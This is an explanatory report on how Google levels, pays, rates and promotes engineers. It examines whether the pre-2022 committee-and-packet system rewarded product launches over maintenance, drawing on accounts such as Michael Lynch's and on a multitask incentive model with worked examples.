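# Google's launch-driven promotion culture and its effect on maintenance and safety work

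## Levels, ratings and promotions at Google

Google promotes its engineers through a formal process that its own staff have criticised for years. Until 2022, a committee of senior employees from outside the candidate's team decided each promotion from a written file. Critics say this process rewarded engineers for launching new things but gave them little for maintaining existing ones. Some blame it for the many products Google has closed. Google introduced a new review system in May 2022 and has changed it since. The company also owns Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory where some staff work on preventing harm from AI systems. If the critics are right about maintenance, those staff may also get little reward for their work.

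### The engineering levels

Every engineering job at Google has a level, which sets the expected scope of work and the pay range. New graduates usually join at L3. The next levels are L4 (Software Engineer III), L5 (Senior), L6 (Staff) and L7 (Senior Staff), and a few people go higher. A written job ladder describes what the company expects at each level. In *Knowledge Sharing*, a chapter of a book by Google engineers, Chen and Barolak explain that the company uses the ladder to calibrate pay and promotion, and expects people to have wider influence as they become more senior.

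Promotion criteria at Google change with level. In StaffEng's *Adam Bender* (2022), an interview with a principal engineer who had then been at Google for about ten years, Bender says engineers reach L4 and L5 mostly by doing more of the same work, such as learning the tools, solving problems faster and writing a lot of code. At L5, the company starts to look for signs of leadership, such as acting as the technical lead on a project.

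Moving to L6, the Staff engineer level, resembles a change of job. Google rarely holds L4 or L5 engineers responsible if they build a sound system and the project fails for business reasons, while it judges Staff engineers on how they choose and frame problems as well as on their technical work. Clear communication and strategic thinking matter more than writing code at this level. A typical L6 problem involves setting the technical direction for several teams of three or four people, or one team of 15 or more, over at least a year.

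Two Google job advertisements also show more emphasis on leadership at a higher level. *Software Engineer III, Infrastructure, Core* (Google, 2026), for an L4 post, lists writing code as the first responsibility. An advertisement from the same month for a Staff job in Google's advertising division (Google, 2026) starts with technical leadership on "high-impact projects" and goes on to coaching a distributed team.

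According to Bender, the quality cited most often in Staff promotion cases is the ability to "reduce chaos from the system", which means cutting complexity and technical debt (shortcuts in old code that make later changes slower). On paper, Google wants its senior engineers to do this work. But Bender had to lobby for a couple of the engineering ladders to name code health as a key skill at Staff level and above. Bender thought the omission was an oversight, which is possible but surprising in a document that covers tens of thousands of people.

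An engineer who wants to reach L6 may have to find a different project if their team has no L6-sized problem, or if a Staff engineer is already working on the one it has. This pressure to find the right project comes from the definition of the level, so it would exist regardless of what a promotion committee read.

### What a level is worth

Each of Google's US job advertisements gives the minimum and maximum target base salary for new hires across all US locations, excluding bonus and stock. The table below uses the two advertisements from August 2026 for L4 and L6. The L5 range comes from the advertisement *Senior Software Engineer*, and *Senior Software Engineer, Flutter Framework* gave the same range in March 2026. The L7 range comes from *Senior Staff Software Engineer, Cloud SQL for SQL Server*. The last column shows total pay as employees reported it to InterviewPal, a careers site,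 as of April 2026.

| Level | Title | Posted base salary | Target bonus | Self-reported total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | Software Engineer III | $147,000–$210,000 | 15% | $288,350 |
| L5 | Senior | $174,000–$252,000 | 15% | $391,000 |
| L6 | Staff | $207,000–$300,000 | 20% | $560,000 |
| L7 | Senior Staff | $262,000–$365,000 | not stated | $735,000 |

Base salary ranges overlap so much that an L4 engineer at the top of the range earns slightly more in base salary than an L6 engineer at the bottom. The midpoint of the base range rises by about 19% from L4 to L5, another 19% to L6 and 24% to L7. Total pay rises faster, by roughly 36%, 43% and 31% for the same steps, and most of the difference is probably stock.

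People who volunteer their pay may not be typical, and InterviewPal offers its self-reported totals only as a rough guide. Older figures show a similar pattern. Business Insider's *Leaked Google pay data reveals the highest salaries the tech giant pays* drew on an internal spreadsheet in which more than 12,000 US employees had also volunteered their 2022 pay. The median total was $279,802, and people at higher levels tended to earn more.

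### Ratings and promotions

A rating is a grade for a person's work over one review period. Since 2022 Google has used five grades, which run from "Not Enough Impact" to "Transformative Impact" (Fortune, 2022). Most people get the middle one, "Significant Impact". All five names contain the word "impact", Google's term for the effect of someone's work on the company or its users. The rating affects pay through a multiplier on the year's bonus and stock award, according to an email from Google's head of compensation reported in NDTV's *Google Revamps Salary Structure Incentivising Top Performers But There's A Catch*.

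To be promoted, a person must already have been doing the next level's work. In *Lessons in software engineering from working at Google*, Gieringer (2022), a former Google engineer, says this takes at least six months of sustained work at the higher level, and perhaps a year. Bender also says about a year. Gieringer sees the rule as a defence against the Peter principle, the tendency of organisations to promote people until they land in a job they can't do. Under this rule, an engineer can do excellent L4 work, and get excellent ratings for it, without getting any closer to L5.

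For most people, a promotion is worth far more over a career than a superb rating. An engineer in the middle of the L5 range has a base salary of $213,000 and a target bonus of 15%, or about $32,000. If a superb rating doubled the bonus, an assumption made for this example, the engineer would gain an extra $32,000 once. Moving to L6 and settling in the middle of that range would raise base salary by $40,500 and the target bonus by nearly $19,000, for a total of about $59,000 a year before any stock. Even a doubled bonus every year would add only a little over half as much.

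Ratings also affect the size of stock awards, but a good rating is still unlikely to add as much as a promotion from L5 to L6, where the self-reported gap in total pay is $169,000 a year. A newly promoted engineer may start low in the new pay range, so it can take some years to get the full gain.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Engineering Career Paths at Big Tech and High-Growth Startups* points out that a senior engineer whose old stock grants have risen sharply may gain little financially from the next promotion. The Interview Guys' *Google Salary Levels in 2026* (2026) estimates that moving from L4 to L5 commonly takes two to four years and that many strong engineers never reach L6. It suggests that staying at one level does little financial harm, because new stock grants can keep raising pay for years. Engineers also want promotion because a higher level brings more responsibility and more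 respect from colleagues.

Ratings matter most at the bottom of the scale. Taro, a careers site, warns that either of the two lowest grades carries a high risk of a performance improvement plan, a formal list of targets that the employee has to meet, generally over three to six months. Romero (2026), in *AI tool exposed years of suppressed pay, Google executive claims*, reports on a lawsuit from August 2026 in which an executive calls a "Not Enough Impact" review "the death knell for advancement". She also alleges that an "Outstanding Impact" rating, the second-highest grade, brought her only a modest raise because her manager had trimmed it to pay a colleague more. No court has ruled on these claims.

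The main dates in what follows are these:

- Until May 2022, Google rates and promotes its engineers twice a year, under a system that staff call Perf.
- In May 2022, Googler Reviews and Development (GRAD) replaces Perf. Google cuts ratings to once a year and holds promotions twice a year.
- In April 2023, Google merges its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind.
- In April 2025, Google lets managers give "Outstanding Impact" to more people. Allwork.Space (2025) reports that slightly smaller rewards for people in the middle of the scale will cover the cost.
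- In 2026, those changes reach bonuses and stock awards for the first time.

### Launches and maintenance

A launch is the release of a new product, feature or system. Maintenance is the work that keeps an existing system correct, reliable and usable, such as fixing bugs, testing, documenting, and moving old code onto newer infrastructure. For example, Google launched the first version of Google Sheets, its online spreadsheet, in 2006, and repairing the charting interface years later was maintenance.

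The charting example comes from *The Google Incentive Mismatch*, a blog post for the software start-up Warp by a former leader of the Sheets team. Users also wanted to select several separate blocks of cells at once, and to insert and delete ranges of cells. Each of these would technically have been a new feature, and therefore a launch, but the team grouped them with the bugs and put them behind "bigger impact" projects. So in Sheets, small new features lost out along with maintenance, and critics who say that Google rewarded launches probably mean large ones.

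Google's job postings show a faint trace of the same preference for launches. Applicants for the L5 job need three years of experience "testing, maintaining, or launching software products", while applicants for the L6 job in advertising need five years of "testing, and launching" them, without "maintaining". This is weak evidence, because the L6 responsibilities still include maintaining software and a single posting doesn't establish a policy.

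### The criticism as a chain of claims

The case against the old system has four steps:

1. Committees saw only documents. The members didn't work with the candidate, so whatever was missing from the file didn't count.
2. Documents favoured launches. An engineer can describe a new product in a paragraph and take credit for it, which is much harder to do with a year in which nothing broke.
3. Engineers adapted. They chose or reshaped projects for how these would look in a promotion case, a habit known as promotion-driven development.
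4. Maintenance and products suffered. Existing products decayed, and Google closed some that it might otherwise have kept.

The former Sheets leader describes seeing most of this firsthand. Engineers on the team wanted to polish the product, but they also wanted promotions, so the team put off that work in favour of projects that "looked better to a promotion committee". Some engineers wrote design documents after they had built the feature, only to explain the work to a committee. Projects had too many "leads" because the title helped to show leadership. Managers created competing new products while older ones languished or closed.

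The post was written by a manager well placed to know, but it is one person's recollection and gives no counts or dates. It appears on the website of a start-up whose founders would like to hire engineers who are tired of this culture, and it includes advice to hire such engineers.

Any of the steps could be wrong even if the others are right. Even if committees read only files, they may still have judged maintenance fairly, especially at L6, provided that reducing chaos counted for as much as Bender suggests. Engineers may have chased launches simply because new things are more fun to build. Google can close a product because few people use it, whatever its builders hoped to gain. Good evidence that engineers gamed their promotion cases would do very little to explain why Google closed a particular product.

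Some people also claim that safety work suffers in the same way as maintenance, but so far this is an analogy, and it is weaker than the four steps it rests on. Safety work here means preventing harm from AI systems through research, evaluations, safeguards, and advice to delay or change a release. Like maintenance, much of this work succeeds when nothing happens, and an engineer who recommends a delay is arguing against somebody else's launch. But the complaint about Sheets doesn't cover safety, and an AI researcher can publish papers, which someone fixing a charting interface usually can't.

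The sections that follow test each claim in turn, beginning with what the committees could actually see.

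## How the promotion committees and packets worked until 2022

Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of human resources, described the old promotion process in detail in *Work Rules!* (2015). Michael Lynch, an engineer who left in 2018 after being denied promotion, also described it in detail in *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself*. Their accounts agree on most of how it worked, although Bock had reason to defend the system and Lynch had reason to criticize it.

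### Applying and building a packet

Engineers and product managers at Google could nominate themselves for promotion, so a manager who disliked or overlooked someone couldn't keep them from being considered just by saying nothing. But the committee looked only at people who came forward, and it learned nothing about engineers who were ready but didn't apply.

The candidate then put together the packet, which, according to Lynch, held written recommendations from teammates, design documents (the plans engineers write for a system), and short essays on why the work deserved a promotion. In the essays, candidates could explain what a stranger couldn't work out from a design document, such as why a problem was hard.

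The packet also tested how well people could write about themselves. A former Google manager who posts as "titzer" on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, thought this put poor writers and poor self-promoters at a disadvantage. A committee of strangers would struggle to tell excellent work described modestly from ordinary work.

Colleagues' reviews were a partial remedy. Bock calls peer feedback an essential part of an engineer's packet. At annual reviews, employees and their managers chose the reviewers together, including junior colleagues as well as peers. These people often know things that a boss doesn't. For example, Bock learned from peer feedback that colleagues found an employee called Sam political, combative and bullying.

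Candidates helped to choose their reviewers, so they could have picked friends. Bock says committees treated a packet with no criticism as a warning sign, because almost everyone who won promotion had some in theirs. Evidence of a serious problem, such as consistently buggy code, was what ruined a candidate's chances. Checking for packets that looked too good was a sensible safeguard, although a candidate who knew about it could ask a friend to add a harmless criticism.

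### The manager's part

The candidate's manager had no vote but still had a lot of influence. Lynch's manager told him he could already do senior-level work and needed the right project to prove it. The same manager moved him off unfinished projects three times in six months because of strategy or staffing changes higher up. An engineer in that position had little to put in a packet, however good the work was.

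The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software Developer Promotions* describes the type of process that Google and Uber used, in which the committee receives the manager's written review along with the self-review and peer reviews.

Managers' opinions also shaped the candidate's ratings, but no manager set a rating alone. Groups of five to ten managers met to compare 50 to 1,000 employees at a time and agree on a fair rating for each. Until 2013 they did this every quarter, on a 41-point scale from 1.0 to 5.0. The average was between 3.3 and 3.4, and Bock says people who averaged 3.7 or more for a few quarters often got promoted. That doesn't prove committees relied on ratings, since a strong engineer would tend to do well with both managers and committees. In late 2013 Google moved more than 6,200 employees, nearly 15% of the company, to a simpler scale of five grades, with "superb" at the top.

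A top rating didn't guarantee promotion. Lynch earned a "Superb", which went to about 5% of employees, in the same cycle that a committee turned him down for the second time.

The manager's written review could not include everything the manager knew. Someone who works with an engineer every day can see who solved a problem when several names are on the design document, and who quietly kept a project from failing. A committee would learn this only if someone wrote it down.

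### The committee and its decision

The committees consisted of senior engineers and managers. Quartz's *Google came up with a formula for deciding who gets promoted* covers a conference talk by Prasad Setty, who led the Google team that analyses employee data. Setty said the committees met off-site, often at the Santa Clara Hilton, and reviewed hundreds of nominations. Lynch describes a small group that spent a day on a handful of packets, with perhaps an hour for each candidate. Both descriptions can be right if many small committees split the nominations.

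Committee members compared candidates with people Google had promoted in earlier years and with the written standards for each level. Bock says the purpose was fairness. If the members applied the standards consistently, an engineer in a weak group of applicants wouldn't be promoted more easily than one in a strong group.

Some evidence suggests that committee decisions were predictable, at least in the clearer cases. Setty's team built a formula to predict promotion decisions and tested it against past results. For almost a third of decisions, it was right 90% of the time, which presumably means it matched what the committee had decided. Using it for those cases would have made about 3% of all promotion decisions wrong. The engineers on the committees refused to use it because they wanted to own their decisions and not "hide behind a black box", as Setty put it.

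The formula's success shows only that committees were predictable. A committee that always undervalued maintenance would be predictable too.

Bock also reports that Google promoted 51% of all the people nominated and 54% of those who worked with much more senior colleagues, so working with them helped a little at most. Candidates at the headquarters in Mountain View did about as well as those elsewhere. Product area made no lasting difference, though rates differed by a few percentage points in some years.

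This last finding counts against the simple criticism that committees favoured fashionable products. But it doesn't settle whether they favoured launches over maintenance, because every product area, including Sheets, had both. Bock's rates also cover only people who applied. If engineers who did mostly maintenance didn't apply because they expected to fail, the success rate could look equal everywhere.

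Candidates heard the result weeks later. Lynch's manager, who had played no part in the decision, read him the committee's reasons. The second committee agreed that Lynch had done senior-level work for six months but thought this was too short a record.

Google's *Hire by committee* explains that when the evidence is thin, hiring committees can put a case on hold while a recruiter gathers more information. Lynch had no such option and would have had to wait for another promotion cycle. For two years he had been hearing that he had a great shot at promotion "in six months". He also complained that the committee's membership kept changing, so an engineer who carefully followed one committee's advice might then face people who cared about something else.

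### How practice changed for junior levels

The Hacker News manager recalled that responsibility for promotions to L5 and below had shifted mostly from engineers to their managers about five years earlier, probably around 2017. The manager welcomed the change despite the extra work, saying that it hurt poor writers less and that engineers spent less time thinking about promotion because they had less control over it. The manager also said the change introduced other biases, but didn't specify them.

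It isn't clear whether managers took over the decision or only the writing. Lynch, who was applying for L5 at around that time, assembled his own packet and said that managers didn't get a vote, so the change either came too late for him or hadn't reached his part of the company. Taro also says that managers gained a much larger role in promotions with GRAD in 2022, which would be odd if they had already been deciding most engineers' promotions. Most likely, managers began to write the case for junior engineers while a committee still made the decision.

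For L6 and above, engineers presumably continued to make their own case. The Hacker News manager said a successful packet showed leadership, difficulty and impact, especially at those levels.

### Why Google took the decision away from managers

According to Laszlo Bock, Google didn't let individual managers decide promotions, hiring, firing, ratings, pay rises, or when to launch a product. Canadian Government Executive's *Work Rules by Laszlo Bock* quotes his main reason, which is that employees depend on their managers and want to please them, so speaking frankly is risky. A manager who can't decide promotions has less power to punish an engineer for disagreeing.

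Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jonathan Rosenberg had a similar worry about managers. Google's "20 percent time" let engineers spend a fifth of their time on projects they chose, and *How Google Works*, by Schmidt and Rosenberg, defends it as a check on "imperial managers". A manager who controlled promotions could easily have undermined that freedom, because few engineers would spend a day a week on something their boss thought was a waste of time.

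Bock's other arguments are mostly about hiring. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *How Google's Rules Can Work in Your Office*, he said managers want to fill a vacancy quickly, prefer people who will do what they're told, and may be tempted to hire a customer's nephew to help win a sale. They also like people who resemble them, such as someone who also loves sailing. The members of a separate committee don't have these incentives and only have to keep the quality of hires high.

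These arguments apply to promotion, but less strongly. When Google hires someone, nobody involved has seen much of the candidate's work, so a committee that reads interview notes knows nearly as much as the manager does. A manager may have watched a candidate for promotion work for years. Taking the decision away from managers still reduces favouritism, but Google also loses the judgement of the person who knows the candidate's work best.

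Still, leaving promotions entirely to managers would have caused real problems:

- **Uneven standards.** Bock compares managers to schoolteachers, some of whom are easy graders and some tough. An engineer with a strict manager could end up earning much less for the same work.
- **Inflation.** Managers feel pressure from employees to rate them generously, and would probably feel more of it over promotions, which are worth more.
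- **Dependence on one person.** An engineer whose manager disliked them would have to change teams or leave.
- **Blind spots.** People like Sam can behave well in front of their boss and badly towards everyone else.

A committee of strangers helps with all four, but it wasn't the only solution. Google already had groups of managers who met to compare ratings and knew something about the people they discussed. A similar group could have decided promotions with less paperwork, although its members might have traded favours and engineers would still have relied on their own managers to argue for them. So the case for committees is strong when the alternative is a single manager who decides alone, but weaker when it is a group of managers who check one another.

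### Women and self-nomination

Google let engineers nominate themselves for promotion, which was meant to make the process more open. In 2010, the company found that its junior female software engineers were promoted at a lower rate than men. Google's *Gather data and measure decisions* attributes the gap to equally qualified women being less likely to nominate themselves.

Success rates alone would hide a gap like this. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women are equally ready for promotion, that 40 of the men and 20 of the women apply, and that committees promote 51% of the applicants in each group. About 20 men and 10 women are promoted, so men get twice as many promotions even though the committees treated every packet equally.

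Google responded with an email from its engineering head, Alan Eustace, according to the Daily Herald's *Data hones Google's gender equality*, an interview with Bock. Eustace told his staff about two studies and reminded them that it was time to apply for promotion. One study found that girls raise their hands less often than boys to answer maths problems, even though they are right more often when they do. The other found that women offer fewer ideas in business meetings. Applications from women then rose sharply, and Google promoted women at a higher rate than men.

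Google also told managers that they had an important part in making people feel able to apply, according to a message quoted in *Why women hold back* (Bohnet and Chilazi, 2025). Bohnet and Chilazi argue that the invitation worked because women knew their managers would back them, which made applying less risky.

The best evidence that the emails mattered is Bock's account in WNYC's *What Google Is Doing to Solve Its Gender Problem* (2015) that Eustace sent the email for about three six-month periods and then forgot, and "the rates went back down". A general trend towards equality could explain the rise when the emails started, but it wouldn't have reversed just when they stopped.

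Rick Klau, a former partner at Google's venture capital arm, says in *Gender, promotions, and the stratosphere* (2022) that the lapse happened while Eustace was on sabbatical, and that Google later made the reminder a formal practice. But Bock mentioned a forgotten email in the interview, which came out before the sabbatical, so Klau may be remembering a second lapse or may have the date wrong.

Google doesn't give the rates in any of these accounts, so it is unclear how large an increase "soared" describes. The emails also weren't a controlled experiment. The Mary Sue's *Google's Using "Very Google-y" Tactics* quotes a 2012 New York Times report in which Bock credits workshops, where senior women encouraged others to apply, with bringing women's promotions into proportion with men's. The emails and the workshops probably overlapped, so either could account for some of the improvement. Google's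 *Focusing on diversity* (2016) says the gap in self-nomination has closed, but it gives no figures either.

Independent research makes the basic story more believable. In three experiments by Joyce He, described by the Rotman School of Management, more than 1,500 people did tasks for cash. When participants had to put themselves forward for a riskier option with better pay, women were up to 25 percentage points less likely than men to choose it. When everyone was in by default and could drop out, women and men took part in nearly equal numbers. Bohnet and Chilazi suggest that employers could consider every qualified person for promotion unless they decline. At Google, this would have meant many more packets to review.

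### The cost in staff time

The packets took a lot of work. Candidates wrote essays, colleagues wrote reviews, managers wrote assessments, and senior engineers spent whole days reading them. Google promoted only 51% of nominees, so nearly half of the packets ended in a refusal, though some of those candidates probably got useful feedback.

Nobody outside Google has a reliable total for the time employees spent on promotions. One anonymous former employee, who had left about a decade earlier, recalled on Hacker News spending two weeks a year on performance reviews. That is about 4% of a working year, or roughly one person's annual output in a group of 25 engineers. The figure covers ratings as well as promotions, and it probably dates from when Google still gave ratings every quarter.

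Other people who worked at Google also complained about the time promotions took. The former Sheets leader at Warp remembered a "perf-season" in which engineers and managers wasted a tremendous amount of time on packets, and some engineers gave talks of doubtful value to show that they contributed to the community. The Hacker News manager, who won three promotions in more than nine years at Google, thought the company spent far too much time discussing and adjusting cases, and that it should make promotion matter less instead of tinkering with the process. By 2022, only 53% of staff considered the review system "time well spent", according to The Information.

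Bock thought the effort was worthwhile because Google's workforce had been growing by roughly 20 to 30% a year, and he saw careful reviews as necessary to help people develop that quickly. Fast growth also strengthens the argument for common standards, because many new managers can't all be expected to agree on what a senior engineer does. But it also means more candidates each cycle, and more senior engineers spending time reading packets.

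## Why a launch made a stronger packet than maintenance

A committee had little information beyond the packet. This favored an engineer who had released a product, because they could point to a date, some users and a design document. An engineer who had spent the same months maintaining an old system had much less to show, for four main reasons.

### What was hard to put on paper

One reason a launch made a stronger packet was that maintenance often lacked a baseline. A new product starts with no users, so an engineer can easily credit the launch with every user the product gains. To show that an old system has improved, an engineer needs to know how bad it was before, and people rarely keep good records on a neglected system. Google's engineering logs don't easily fill the gap. *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt* (Jaspan and Green, 2023) compared 117 metrics from those logs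 with engineers' own reports of technical debt. No single metric predicted the reports, and the statistical models explained less than 1% of the variation. An engineer can still show that one particular system fails less often, but only if somebody was counting its failures before the repairs began.

Maintenance also has no event like a launch for an engineer to cite. In a chapter on retiring old systems, from the same book as *Knowledge Sharing*, Google includes itself among the companies whose culture emphasises building and shipping new products quickly. The chapter's example of a clear milestone is launching a set of features by next quarter. The costs of leaving an old system alone are "not readily observable", so it can be hard to persuade anyone to fund the clean-up.

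Credit for maintenance is also harder to claim. Someone who repairs a system is usually repairing somebody else's design, and much of the benefit goes to other people, who lose less time to its failures. Many people could claim credit for a launch too, as on the Sheets team with its many "leads", but they at least had that title to share.

The last problem is that good maintenance often works by preventing things from happening. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from an engineer at a car company. A committee member reading about a prevented outage has to believe that it would have happened, and has only the candidate's word for how bad it would have been.

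Maintenance still had some value in a packet. *Eliminating Toil*, a chapter by Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, says the company rewards "grungy work" when it is unavoidable and has a big effect, but warns that "you can't make a career out of grunge". That warning is mostly about toil, meaning manual, repetitive work that leaves a service no better than before, so it doesn't cover all maintenance. Cleaning up a messy set of alerts, for example, doesn't count as toil.

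Google also had an official group for improving its code. In a reply to a reader of the Google blog post *Code Health*, Kanat-Alexander (2017) wrote that some people worked on this full time and that the company could recognise and reward them for it. This is a fair counterexample, but it doesn't show how often such people won promotion, and most engineers weren't in the group.

### Michael Lynch's two applications

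Lynch ran into all four problems. In *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself*, he says his main responsibility for the first two years was an old data pipeline, a chain of programs that processes data in stages. It had been in maintenance mode for years, but the load on it had grown, and it often crashed silently or produced wrong output. Each failure took days to diagnose because nobody had written documentation since the original design.

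Lynch fixed dozens of bugs and wrote automated tests to stop them from coming back. He deleted thousands of lines of code and documented the system as he learned it, so his teammates could repair it too.

The pipeline recorded few metrics, and those got worse. The bug count rose because Lynch was finding bugs, and the failure count rose because he had made the pipeline stop when something looked wrong instead of passing bad data along. The real gain was the time developers no longer spent on repairs, which nobody tracked.

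Lynch had put his own projects on hold, sometimes for months, to help a teammate whose launch was at risk. He thinks this was right for the team but looked bad in his promotion packet, because a committee would see the teammate as a leader who could coordinate several developers and Lynch as someone whose work could wait.

The committee turned Lynch down, saying he hadn't proved he could handle technical complexity and that it couldn't see his impact on Google. Only his side is public, and the committee may have had a point about complexity, since fixing bugs and deleting dead code can be excellent L4 work without being L5 work. The complaint about impact looks more like a problem of missing evidence.

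At first, Lynch decided to do the same work but keep better records. His team was getting a lot of false alarms by email. Before fixing them, he now planned to set up metrics so that his next packet could include a graph of the alarms going down. He also got a promising new project that used machine learning to automate a task hundreds of people were doing by hand. The project gave him a junior developer to lead.

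He changed his mind after Google stopped giving its staff lavish holiday gifts. He heard one employee tell another that they were in a business relationship with the company, and asked himself why he was doing work that served Google's interests but not his own. From then on, he did only the tasks that would help his case for promotion.

Lynch had judged code by whether the team could maintain it for the next five years, but he began to judge it by whether it would last until his promotion. He stopped reporting or fixing bugs unless they threatened his launch, got out of maintenance duties and went from conducting one or two job interviews a week to none. This part of his story is easier to believe because he is describing how his own work got worse, while people who complain about a promotion system usually describe how others exploited it.

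Then management gave the machine-learning project to a sister team in India. In exchange, Lynch's team got an undocumented system that ran on outdated infrastructure and that Google still depended on. He had to move it to a new framework while keeping it running. His two months on the machine-learning project added nothing to his packet because he hadn't released anything.

Six weeks before the end of the review period, management dissolved his whole team and sent its projects to India as well. This happened often enough at Google that staff called it a "defrag".

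Lynch applied anyway, and got his top rating and second refusal. He points out that the six months the committee accepted as senior-level work were those when he was working only for promotion. But he doesn't mention launching anything in that period, and he spent part of it moving an old system to new infrastructure, which is maintenance. So this committee apparently recognised senior-level work without a launch. Lynch's story is good evidence that maintenance counted for little when nobody had recorded its effects, but weaker evidence that committees insisted on launches.

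### The multitask model

Economists had a general explanation for Lynch's first refusal and his response to it long before he joined Google. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure some of them better than others. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging qualities such as curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on tested skills.

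Suppose task 1 is launches and task 2 is maintenance. The engineer puts effort e₁ into launches and e₂ into maintenance. The employer can't see the effort and has only a measure of each task:

x₁ = e₁ + ε₁ and x₂ = e₂ + ε₂

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are random errors that average zero, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². A large σ₂² means that the measure of maintenance is mostly noise. Pay, w, depends on the measures:

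w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β

The fixed salary is β, and α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for each unit of measured launches and maintenance. Effort costs the engineer C(e₁, e₂) in time and fatigue, and r is how much the engineer dislikes risk. If the two errors are independent, the package is worth this much to the engineer:

α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + β − C(e₁, e₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

The last term is the extra pay people want for bearing uncertainty, because tying pay to a noisy measure leaves part of that pay to chance.

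The engineer adds effort to a task until the cost of a little more equals the reward for it. In the central version of the model, the cost depends only on total effort, e₁ + e₂, so an extra hour of maintenance always costs the engineer the same as an extra hour on a launch. If launches pay even slightly more, the engineer does better to spend every hour on them. To get both kinds of work, the employer has to set α₁ equal to α₂.

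Raising α₂ to match α₁ gets expensive when the measure of maintenance is poor, because the engineer's pay then depends on luck. If there is no usable measure, α₂ has to be zero, and α₁ must be zero too if the employer wants any maintenance done. The best contract is then a fixed salary, even if the employer can measure launches perfectly. People still work for a fixed salary in this model because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that they enjoy working up to a point and don't mind how the employer divides their time.

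In practice, tasks compete for time less completely than this. For the case where the employer can't measure maintenance but the engineer does some anyway, the best reward for launches is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on launches and on maintenance. C₁₁ is how quickly extra launch work gets more tiring as the engineer does more of it, and C₂₂ is the same for maintenance. C₁₂ is how much harder a little more launch work makes it to do more maintenance.

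If the measure of launches is perfect, σ₁² is zero and the bottom of the fraction is 1. If B₁ and B₂ are also 1, the reward for a launch should equal its full value when the tasks don't compete at all and C₁₂ is zero, half its value when C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, and zero when the tasks compete completely. The right reward therefore depends on how much other work the launch crowds out, as well as on how good the launch is.

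Google promoted people instead of paying them a commission on each launch. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2018) argues that career incentives cause much the same problems as bonuses, since some signs of good performance are easier to see than others. The model doesn't fit promotions exactly, because pay in the model rises steadily while a promotion is a yes-or-no decision. He warns that all-or-nothing targets invite gaming. A salesperson who can't reach this month's target may save sales for the next one, and an engineer who had given up on one promotion cycle would have had a similar reason to delay a launch.

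Holmström also discusses effort that improves only the measure. Some managers at the American bank Wells Fargo, under heavy pressure to sell more products to each customer, opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it later paid $185 million in penalties. Lynch did nothing like this, but it troubled him that he was asking how to make a problem look challenging when he should have been asking how to solve it.

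Some evidence for the theory comes from outside software. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a study of electronics companies, which used their own salaried sales staff more often when it was difficult to measure what each salesperson had sold. The pattern was similar in fast-food chains, where managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit, while franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales, along with the long-term value of the business. Other theories could also explain these findings. They are about how firms pay people and don't show how strongly Google's engineers reacted to promotion incentives.

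Under the model, Google could have addressed the problem by rewarding maintenance on whatever evidence existed, making launches count less toward promotion, or giving the two kinds of work to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that splitting jobs this way lets an employer strongly reward measurable work without drawing effort away from work that is harder to measure.

Google partly split the work this way with its reliability engineers and the Code Health group. But the split has limits, as Holmstrom and Milgrom admit, because quality often can't be separated from output. The person who writes a new feature also decides how hard it will be to maintain. The reliability engineers also needed protection from too much routine work. Google aimed to keep this toil below half of each engineer's time, and the average in surveys was about 33%, although some engineers reported 80%.

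### A worked example

The multitask model is about how an employer should set rewards. A simpler calculation gives an idea of what the wrong rewards cost.

Suppose an engineer has 24 weeks before the next promotion packet is due and spends L weeks on launches and M weeks on maintenance. The value to the company is √L + √M, so each extra week on either kind of work adds less than the one before, and the two kinds are equally valuable.

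The packet can't show all of this. Launches appear at full value, but only a fraction p of the value of maintenance reaches the committee. Call p the documented share. The engineer wants the strongest possible packet and so maximises:

√L + p√M, where L + M = 24

Extra time on launches strengthens the packet at a rate of 1/(2√L), and extra time on maintenance does so at a rate of p/(2√M). These rates are equal at the best split, since otherwise the engineer could gain by moving time from one to the other. That gives √M/√L = p, or M/L = p².

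| Documented share (p) | Weeks on launches | Weeks on maintenance | Value to the company | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 6.93 | none |
| 0.5 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 6.57 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 22.6 | 1.4 | 5.94 | 14% |
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 4.90 | 29% |

Because p is squared, time on maintenance falls much faster than the documented share. An engineer who can show half the value of maintenance spends a quarter as much time on it as on launches. The company then loses only 5%, which a manager might never notice, but one more day of maintenance would be worth twice as much to the company as the last day spent on launches.

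The percentages depend on the square roots and on treating both kinds of work as equally valuable, so they aren't an estimate of what Google lost. The direction of the effect is more reliable.

Real engineers care about more than their packets. If the engineer gives the company's value as much weight as the packet, and p is 0.25, the best split is about 17.3 weeks of launches and 6.7 of maintenance. The loss then shrinks from 14% to under 3%. This supports the view of the Hacker News manager who wanted Google to make promotion matter less. Lynch, by contrast, went from caring about both to caring only about the packet.

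An engineer can also raise the documented share, p. If two weeks of setting up metrics and drawing graphs raise it from 0.25 to 0.5, the engineer has 22 weeks left for other work and spends 4.4 of them on maintenance. The packet gets stronger, and the value to the company rises from 5.94 to 6.29, even though the record-keeping produced nothing of value to the company directly. Lynch's plan for the false alarms was therefore sensible for him and for Google, and some of the paperwork that engineers complained about was probably useful.

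### Neglect that compounds

The example's largest omission is the effect of skipped maintenance over time. It covers a single 24-week period, after which everything starts afresh, so the only loss is the value of the skipped work. In real systems, the loss carries over to the next period and grows.

Repenning and Sterman studied this in more than a dozen detailed cases, in industries from semiconductors to oil. In their model, output depends on hours worked and on the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour produces. Capability builds up slowly when people invest in it and declines when they don't.

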